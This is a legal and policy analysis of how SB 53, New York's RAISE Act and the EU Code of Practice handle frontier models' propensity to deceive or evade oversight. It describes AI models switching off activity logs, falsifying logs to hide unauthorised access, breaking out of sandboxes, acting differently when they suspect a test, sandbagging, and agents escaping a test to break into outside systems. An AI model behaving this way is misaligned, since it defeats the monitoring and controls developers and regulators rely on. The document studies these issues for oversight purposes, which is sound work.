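Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release models for maintaining customers' servers. Both companies are large frontier developers. Both models would try to switch off the activity log once every 2,000 sessions, but neither company knows this yet.

Alder promises in its framework to run 20,000 trials before each release. If the model tries to switch off the log more than twice, Alder will hold it back for further training. Birch promises in its framework to run capability tests, restrict the model's permissions and use a monitor, and to carry out "further evaluations where appropriate".

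If Alder keeps its promise, it should expect about ten attempts. The chance of two or fewer is only about 0.3%, so it will almost certainly have to delay the release. Birch can release its model on schedule, and its customers will face the risk that Alder found.

Now suppose Alder is short of time and runs only 1,000 trials. There is a 61% chance that it sees no attempts. Reassured by seeing none, it releases the model. Alder has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. Once New York's law takes effect, it could face a second penalty there. Birch's model is just as dangerous, and Birch knows less about it than Alder knows about its own, but Birch has complied with its framework despite running no trials of this kind.

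New York's Attorney General could argue that "where appropriate" isn't a detailed description. Birch could then describe its capability tests and monitor at greater length, but it still wouldn't have to test how often the model tries to switch off the log. The 2025 bill, by contrast, would have barred both companies from deployment if the risk was unreasonable, whatever they had promised.

### Vague promises and tests that go out of date

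The example supports the criticism that the laws reward vague promises. Alder's lawyers might advise it to replace "will run 20,000 trials" with "may conduct additional testing". If enough companies took that advice, the published frameworks would become less informative, even though transparency is the main purpose of both laws.

SB 53's opponents also complained about a lack of standards, though for different reasons. One critic, quoted in a Stateline story published by the Kiowa County Press, called the bill "untethered to measurable standards" and said its vague mandates would burden companies. The same critic called it "overly prescriptive", which is hard to reconcile with the first complaint, because making the bill less vague would require it to prescribe more.

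According to another analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. These audits alone would not have solved the problem, because an auditor would have caught Alder's 19,000 missing trials but found no violation at Birch.

The incentive to be vague may be weaker than the example suggests, because the penalties are small. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. The delay would probably cost Alder more than the fine. Some companies will also want a specific framework to reassure customers or recruit safety researchers. But fines this small may also fail to make companies keep specific promises.

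Defenders of flexible laws usually argue that a fixed test would soon be obsolete. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that "adaptability is critical" in regulating a technology "still in its infancy". Bommasani and colleagues provide evidence for it, describing evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc" and reporting that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. They also advise policymakers to allow for replacing metrics, not just updating the numbers, although that advice concerns the thresholds that determine whom a policy covers.

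A later finding supports the defence. A propensity test written into law in mid-2025 might well have relied on a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that models can do much more without writing their reasoning down, so such a test would already be less informative.

This is a good argument against putting one particular test in a statute, but not against requiring each developer to choose a test and set its own limit. The first version of the RAISE Act, from March 2025, came close to requiring this. That text, published by the New York State Senate, required a developer's protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Birch's "where appropriate" would probably have failed that standard, but legislators removed the standard before passing the bill in June.

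The California policy report doesn't endorse any bill, and parts of it favour firmer rules. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history of the tobacco industry that transparency alone isn't enough and that someone independent must verify companies' claims. They also warn that early choices are hard to reverse, as with the internet. Researchers had identified its security weaknesses before 1988, when a student's program compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day, but many of the weaknesses remained as the network grew. On this view, waiting for a mature science of evaluation also has a drawback, because companies will have settled into their own practices by then.

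The sponsors have mostly defended requiring a plan and have said less about what it should contain. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that the act would ensure the most advanced developers "have a plan to avoid putting our safety at risk". In his statement in the committee analysis of SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, emphasises that developers must write, implement and publish a framework, and doesn't discuss fixed tests.

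On 15 May, Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which would require the Department of Financial Services office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would review the standards every year and update them where necessary to reflect new science, more advanced models, critical safety incidents or gaps in the rules.

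The bill doesn't mention propensities, but the office would have to consider industry best practices and the laws of other jurisdictions, which would give it a reason to look at the Code. The office could then require Birch to choose its own propensity test and publish a limit. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and Gounardes will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the 2025–2026 session ends.

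## What developers must disclose, and what they have published

A developer that has measured how often its model tries to evade monitoring can give the result to the public, to a regulator, or to outside evaluators who can check it. Under the Code, developers give most of this information to the AI Office and very little to the public. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely more on publication but require only summaries. None of the three requires developers to publish how often their models misbehave, so most figures now available are ones companies chose to release.

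### What the AI Office receives

A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report, which documents the model's risks and safeguards, by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.1 requires "a high-level description" of the model's propensities and of how they differ from those of the developer's other models (European Commission, 2025). A single paragraph calling the model honest and obedient might satisfy that. Measure 7.3 is stricter, requiring the developer to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and to explain how it ran and scored each test. The developer therefore can't leave out worrying results, but it has nothing to report from tests it never ran. This is one reason it matters whether the Code makes propensity tests compulsory.

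The Model Report must also contain or link to a model specification, which sets out the principles the developer wants the model to follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with. The specification includes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. It is relevant to the Code's entry on misalignment with human intent because it at least records what the developer intends.

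The AI Office could compare a developer's specification with the developer's own audits. Anthropic's specification, known as Claude's Constitution, has a passage, quoted in cheema, that encourages the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The model might have made the same choices for other reasons, so this figure doesn't prove that it fell short of the specification in 43% of cases, but it gives the AI Office grounds to ask for the transcripts.

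The Code requires developers to give the AI Office, without being asked, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a test of an agent, one sample might be the full record of a run. Five samples show what a test looked like but will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, five samples have only about a 14% chance of including an example (1 − 0.97^5). The developer must therefore add any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples. It would need about 100 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs.

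Measure 7.2 may be the most useful provision for propensities. It requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that relies on its model's good behaviour should therefore state what behaviour would undermine the justification, for example more than one attempt to disable logging per 10,000 sessions. If the model exceeds that rate after release, the developer must update the report. This comes close to a threshold for a propensity, although a cautious developer might prefer a vaguer condition, such as "a material change in behaviour".

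A signatory must also update its report after other events, including a material change in the model's propensities or a near miss involving the model or a similar one. For its most capable models, it normally has to provide a new version at least every six months. The report must also describe how the propensities of future models may differ. Developers can't predict this with much confidence, but the AI Office could later use the forecasts to check how well a company understood its own training methods.

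The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report first. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so if it placed the model on the EU market that day, its full report was due no later than 30 November.

### What the public sees in the EU

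Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it can omit the model specification, the samples and any rates. If the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary.

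A developer could probably comply by writing that it tested for loss of control, found the risk acceptable, and monitors the model's actions. An outside researcher would learn almost nothing about the model's propensities from this.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing test questions can spoil the test, and a list of the actions that a monitor misses would help anyone trying to avoid it, possibly including the model. Companies may also be more open with a regulator if competitors can't read their reports. But these reasons apply much less to the number of trials, the kind of setting and the resulting rate. A company can publish "four attempts to disable logging in 20,000 simulated server jobs" without revealing the test questions.

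The Code's approach depends heavily on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to read the full reports. In a statement published with the Code and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. They assumed only about five to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. Even with so few companies, a Model Report for each leading model every six months would be a lot of technical reading, and the public summaries wouldn't give outsiders enough detail to catch what the office missed.

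### California's transparency reports

SB 53 gives the public a larger role by requiring developers to publish a transparency report on or before the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far third parties were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The law lets developers include all this in a system card, the long technical document that many already publish with a new model.

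This list doesn't mention the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, Alder must summarise its 20,000 trials testing whether the model switches off the activity log, while Birch, which promised only capability tests, has no result of that kind to summarise. The statute sets no format for a summary, so even Alder could write that its model had "a low rate of attempts to disable logging" without saying whether "low" meant one in 50 or one in 50,000.

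The duty applies when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so a model that a company keeps for its own use needs no transparency report, however capable it is. A limited release does count. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, but SB 53 treats both as deployed.

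SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up below the revenue threshold would violate the law if it published no transparency report or lied about catastrophic risk, but it would not face the penalty. Other laws against deception might still apply to the lie.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another "reasonable" schedule. For models that might deceive their developer, this may be SB 53's most important disclosure, because AI agents used inside an AI company may have access to its code, training systems and monitoring software.

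An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Very few people will read the summaries, because the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and the state's public records law doesn't apply. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover internal-use risk. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other state agencies, but that permission doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the civil penalty, therefore has no express right to see them.

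Suppose Alder's monitor caught 40 attempts by Alder's own agents to switch off the activity log in one quarter. Alder might tell the office that "monitoring contained all observed attempts". An official with some technical knowledge would want to know how many attempts the monitor caught, in how many sessions, and what share of attempts it usually catches. If it catches 80%, about ten more attempts probably went unnoticed. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand this information.

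### Redactions, omissions and misleading statements

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could cite public safety to withhold exactly how its model got past a monitor, but that reason would less easily justify withholding how often this happened.

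A developer may not need to redact anything, because the law asks for a summary and the developer can leave a number out of it without justifying the omission. The rules on redaction therefore protect the public less than they seem to.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements fills part of this gap. It covers any statement by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, including in interviews and social media posts, and any statement by a large developer about complying with its framework. Suppose a company announces that its model "never tried to evade monitoring in our tests" but doesn't mention that it ran only 40 trials. The statement is literally true, but 40 clean trials are compatible with the model trying to evade monitoring about 7% of the time. The Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading, and the company could reply that it was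 reasonable and made in good faith. The company could have avoided this dispute by publishing the number of trials.

The ban covers only some claims about propensities. If a company advertises a flattering chatbot as "always honest", the claim has little to do with the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so consumer protection law is a more natural remedy.

### New York's equivalents

New York Senate bill *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, repeats California's rules on transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements almost word for word. New York's penalties also apply only to large developers.

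New York differs from California mainly in what the state can do with the information. A developer needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may share these summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report, which can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The office could therefore report, for example, that several unnamed companies had found agents interfering with logs during internal work.

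The office could use its rulemaking power to require developers to publish the number of trials and the observed rate for each behavioural test. This would add almost no work, because developers already have these numbers.

The RAISE Act's confidentiality clause appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California puts the equivalent duty in the same section as its transparency rules, and New York's drafters probably moved it without correcting the reference. A journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the reports. But a court would probably find that the legislature meant to keep them confidential, and the general exemption for trade secrets might apply anyway.

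Large developers must also pay a share of the office's costs, and the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators can examine a model in more depth than the public can, and they have more time for one model than a regulator usually does. Of the three instruments, only the Code requires developers to give them access. It also prohibits developers from training their models on an evaluator's prompts or the responses to them without permission. This matters especially for propensities, because a model trained on a test may learn to behave well only in similar situations.

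A signatory must include available reports from its evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, but the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. Evaluators can also send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office. A signatory that used no independent evaluator must justify this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only that a large developer describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved, so a developer could report that they were not involved at all.

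Recent experience suggests that outside scrutiny reveals things companies miss. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Anthropic's models had reached real systems during tests. The search found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered that it had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. An outside evaluator could not have searched that many records without Anthropic's help, but Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not expected an outside review.

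On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident involving Mythos 5 in its own testing. Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, alongside an independent report from the institute. Readers could compare the two accounts, which would have been impossible if the institute had needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

### Protection for employees

If a company leaves a worrying result out of its reports, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update whoever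 made the report each month on the investigation, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The definition covers people who test models for deception. It probably doesn't cover an engineer on the payroll software team who notices that an agent has been faking its test results. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Late amendments removed SB 53's protection for contractors, though AI companies often use them to test models and review transcripts.

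SB 53 protects a covered employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has violated SB 53. The second ground may be easier to use for propensities. An employee at Alder who knows that the company skipped 19,000 promised trials can report a breach of its framework. An employee at Birch who has seen the same behaviour in Birch's model can't point to a broken promise and would have to show a danger on the scale of 50 casualties. The wording of a company's framework therefore affects what its staff can safely report.

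A covered employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 needs to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also award attorney's fees.

Unlike SB 53, the final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState. New York's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to the public, but the state does not require AI companies to run an anonymous reporting channel.

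The Code deals with whistleblowers only indirectly. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and gives non-retaliation and an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy as examples. In July 2025, the chairs of the drafting group acknowledged remaining gaps in the legal protection and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel, which it did that November. The Code's wording is broader than California's in one respect, because it concerns information about systemic risks, which don't have to meet a threshold of deaths or damage.

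### Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic publishes more about its models' propensities than the law requires. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, it deliberately weakened a sandbox to give models an opportunity they wouldn't normally have. It then measured how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

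A fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% probably means nothing. Readers need to know the number of scenarios to judge how precise a figure like 3.1% is. Three cases in 97 scenarios would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 9%, while 31 cases in 1,000 would give one of about 2% to 4%.

The improvement may also be smaller in real use than in the test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. On Anthropic's internal measure, awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.1 in 35% of transcripts and Mythos 5.2 in a larger share. cheema finds the card's wording on this confusing and its disclosure of results incomplete. Anthropic could address both complaints without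 running new tests.

Anthropic does publish unflattering results. Its card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows are false. The card also reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when the models were tested as agents with production safeguards turned off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

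The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that monitoring, rather than a test, found one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 cases daily. Anthropic concluded that the model took these actions to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring found no sandbagging or strategic evasion of oversight, but because monitors miss some cases, this is only modest evidence that there was none.

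Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some redactions, explains how the company uses such results to reach an overall judgement. One claim, about capability, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Several are about propensity, including that severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring and blocking systems that Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that relevant propensities could change suddenly as models grow and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

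The report's headings state these conclusions in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and don't tie them to a maximum rate of misbehaviour. The two thresholds that Anthropic updated in August concern capabilities in automating AI research and in novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic considers the risk from misalignment low, but not whether it would have delayed the release of Mythos 5.2 if the rate in the sandbox test had been 10% instead of 3.1%.

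Anthropic also argues in the report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from its own internal use of its models than from customers' use. If so, California has made information about the more dangerous use confidential. Anthropic published its analysis of internal use anyway, with a detailed description of its internal monitoring.

The system cards also take some effort to use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the latest card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the section on alignment risk as a "delta", a list of changes since the previous assessment. Readers need both documents to understand the current assessment. In another heading, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about a separate threat model. Outsiders can make such criticisms only because the card is public and detailed.

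### What the law required, and what others disclosed

SB 53 required Anthropic to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for Mythos 5.2 and of their results. If the sandbox test was part of those assessments, Anthropic had to mention the outcome in some form. It chose to give the exact percentage and compare it with earlier models. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic also had to give the AI Office every result relevant to the systemic risks, with samples, but it could have described them to the European public in general terms. Neither SB 53 nor the Code required the long public risk report, which Anthropic produces under its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

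Documents from 2025 show some of what other companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, no American law required it to disclose how often the model was deceptive. It still published an estimate that the model's reasoning version was deceptive in 2.1% of responses, down from 4.8% for the older o3 model, based on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use.

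In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the warning levels for loss of control depend on a model's capabilities, specifically whether it has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. These levels can show when a model has become able to escape oversight, but not how often it would try. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required more than Meta's framework covered, because a large developer's framework must address models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

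xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework set a numerical limit on one propensity, dishonesty. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to be dishonest in less than 50% of cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie and compares their answers with what they say when there is no pressure. The Code leaves limits of this kind optional. Outsiders can easily check this one, but 50% is very lenient.

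| Developer and document | What it measured | Setting | What would change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 card (November 2026) | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox: 3.1% of scenarios | Deliberately weakened sandbox | An overall judgement of risk, expressed in words |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 launch (August 2025) | Deceptive responses: 2.1% | Conversations representative of ChatGPT use | Capability levels in its framework |
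| Google DeepMind, framework (September 2025) | Stealth and situational awareness, both capabilities | Tests of what the model can do | Capability levels |
| Meta, framework (February 2025) | No loss-of-control propensity | Cyber, chemical and biological threats | Whether the model would enable a catastrophic attack |
| xAI, framework (August 2025) | Dishonesty on MASK | Pressure to lie | A rate of 50% or more |

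Readers can't use the percentages in the table to rank the companies, because they describe different behaviours in different settings. A model that lies in 40% of cases under heavy pressure might be more honest in ordinary use than one that deceives in 2% of everyday conversations. Regulators who want comparable figures will have to specify at least one common test, or run it themselves.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

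OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A longer version of the card explains how users can limit the websites the agent visits, and warns that internet access carries risks such as leaked credentials.

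Within days, the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework in place before deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.

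OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue goals over long periods without help. It had included a statement in the model's safety report to clarify this.

OpenAI's reading is a complete defence only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The system card's introduction casts slight doubt on this, because it describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The model could still lack the kind of autonomy the framework covers, since a model can do long tasks under a user's direction without it. But a court would want to know how OpenAI tested for long-range autonomy and what result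 would have triggered the safeguards.

SB 53 doesn't explain how to interpret an ambiguous framework. A court could adopt the developer's reading, since the developer wrote the document and knows what it intended. Or it could adopt the reading most natural to the public, since the law requires publication so that outsiders can hold companies to their promises. The second approach would give developers a reason to write clearly, and it fits the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally.

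OpenAI clarified its framework in a safety report. If the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI didn't have to do anything else. If it materially changed the meaning, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Without that requirement, a company could narrow its promises one model at a time in documents that few people read closely.

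SB 53's good-faith exception would help OpenAI with only part of the case, because it covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with a framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could be liable for a violation even if it sincerely believed that it had complied, although the penalty would depend on the violation's severity.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the GPT-5.3-Codex case as part of a pattern in which companies set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. It adds that companies write the standards by which others judge them, and that those standards are largely inadequate. The case supports the point that companies write their own standards, whichever side is right about the wording, because the dispute is about a sentence that OpenAI drafted and could rewrite.

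California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced any action or finding on the allegation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal deployment (Fortune, 2026). Most of the evidence that could resolve these doubts is in OpenAI's own logs, and the summaries of internal-use risk that it must send to California are confidential.

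## Deceiving the developer as a reportable incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report to the state. Three require death, injury or other harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

In SB 53, this clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

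The risk condition was a late addition. A California Legislature committee analysis from July 2025 describes a version without it, which would have covered any such deception outside a designed test. That version also made theft of model weights reportable whether or not it caused harm. According to a later legislative analysis, by September legislators had responded to opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They kept deception reportable without harm but added the risk condition.

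The wording oddly defines an incident as a kind of model. "A frontier model that uses deceptive techniques" could describe a habit, as "a driver who speeds" does. But the state's reporting mechanism must include the date of the incident, so a single occasion is presumably enough.

### Deceptive techniques and the question of intent

SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". In ordinary English, a model uses one if it does something likely to make people believe a falsehood, such as logging a safety check it never ran. A technique probably counts even if the developer isn't fooled, because the clause concerns what the model does and not whether the deception succeeds. The evidence would usually be a mismatch between two records, such as an activity log with no file transfers and a network record of one.

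A mismatch could also be a mistake, since an agent that loses track of a long job may write a false entry. The statute never mentions intent, but the model must use the techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests a purpose. If the clause required human-like intent, it would be almost useless, because nobody knows how to prove that a model has it.

It is more workable to ask what the behaviour is directed at. SB 53 gives this some support by defining an AI model as a system that infers how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". If software can have objectives under the statute, a court can say it acted for a purpose without deciding whether it has a mind.

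Developers can look for a purpose in this sense. After finding a false entry, engineers could give the model 1,000 similar jobs and set up a random half of them so that an honest entry would trigger an alert. Suppose the model falsifies the log in 30 of those 500 jobs but in only one of the other 500. If the model were just careless, and errors were equally likely in both halves, the chance of a split this lopsided would be less than 1 in 60 million. The model's written reasoning might provide more direct evidence, but a model that can plan without writing may leave no such evidence.

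### Whom the model deceives, and about what

This kind of incident occurs only if a model deceives its own developer. Deceiving the staff who supervise the model clearly counts. Deceiving an AI monitor that the developer runs probably counts too, just as someone who tricks a bank's alarm system deceives the bank.

The clause doesn't cover deception of a developer's customers. It doesn't apply, for example, if an agent at an insurance company hides its actions from the insurer's security team, because the insurer didn't train the model. This makes the clause narrower than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its developer "or user". An outside evaluator isn't the developer either, although it may pass a false result on to the developer in its report.

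The deception must also be aimed at "controls or monitoring", which SB 53 doesn't define. Controls presumably include permissions, sandboxes and approval steps, while monitoring includes logs and the people or programs that read them. Many false statements by agents affect neither. For example, an agent that falsely says it has finished a piece of code deceives the developer about its work, but not necessarily about controls or monitoring.

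One way to assess whether a model's deception was meant to subvert a control is to ask what would have happened if the model had told the truth. If an alert would have gone off, or an engineer would have refused permission, the falsehood could have subverted a control. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that this was the purpose of the deception.

### The evaluation exception and the risk condition

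The evaluation exception depends on what the testers intended. The best evidence is a test plan, written beforehand, showing that they meant to give the model a reason and an opportunity to deceive them. The model's belief about whether it is being tested is irrelevant, so the exception does not cover a model that falsifies a real log because it mistakes the job for a test.

Developers could abuse the exception by adding a line to every test plan saying that the test is also designed to elicit deception. A court could disregard that line and ask whether anything in the test was likely to elicit deception. Broad red-teaming is a harder case, because testers who look for any bad behaviour are also looking for deception.

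The condition that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" is more open to argument, because the clause gives no baseline for the increase. It could mean that the deception itself makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by misleading the staff who supervise a dangerous system. Or it could mean that the incident reveals a higher risk than the developer had estimated. The word "demonstrates" fits the second reading better, since an incident can demonstrate a risk that already existed.

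Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model tends to hide from monitoring in many situations. The model then falsifies a log in a way that is 20 times likelier if it has that tendency than if it doesn't. The developer should raise its estimate to about 17%, because the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99. This calculation doesn't assume that the model intended to deceive.

Under SB 53, the duty to report a propensity also depends on the model's capabilities and affordances. A model that lacks the skill or access to cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage poses little catastrophic risk, however often it lies. The bar is high because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the clause requires a material increase in a risk that is already material. The developer makes the initial judgement on all of this.

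### New York's version

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats the clause word for word. From January 2027, the office in New York's Department of Financial Services could issue rules that explain "deceptive techniques" or give examples of a material increase in risk.

California repeats the clause in its whistleblower rules, but there it covers any "foundation model", not just a frontier model. An employee whose job covers the risk of deception by a smaller model may therefore qualify for protection, even though the company has no duty to report that model's deception. New York's Act contains no whistleblower rules.

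New York's first draft of the RAISE Act, from March 2025, could have covered a model's unrequested behavior without proof of a deceptive purpose. The New York State Senate's text defined a "safety incident" to include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that quietly gave itself administrator rights might have met that definition without misleading anyone. But agents do many harmless things that users didn't request, so whether such behavior counted as an incident would have depended almost entirely on the evidence of risk.

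### Deception under the EU Code

The Code does not make deception reportable by itself. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) ties incident reports to outcomes such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches. If a model falsified a log without harming anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model also caused a listed outcome, for example by breaching the logging system's security seriously enough to qualify.

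Signatories have to deal with deception earlier, both as a source of risk and because it can make their tests less valid, for example through sandbagging. The Code's security rules also treat AI models as possible "insider threats", a category that includes disgruntled employees.

The AI Office may still learn about a falsified log through an updated Model Report. The log could count as a "near miss", which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The developer may have to update the report if a near miss materially undermines its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Evidence that a test was much less valid than the developer believed, such as the discovery that a model sandbagged it, may also require an update.

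The Code gives developers "a reasonable amount of time" to complete such an update, so the AI Office might hear of the deception later than California would, but it should learn more. An updated Model Report must include relevant test results and a revised justification for the risk. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could report an incident there without saying how often the model had deceived it before.

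### A model falsifies a log during routine work

The first of four hypothetical cases involves Alder, the company that promised 20,000 trials in its framework. Alder uses its own model to maintain its training servers. The model opens a folder it has no permission to use, then rewrites the activity log to hide the access. A separate network record reveals the change.

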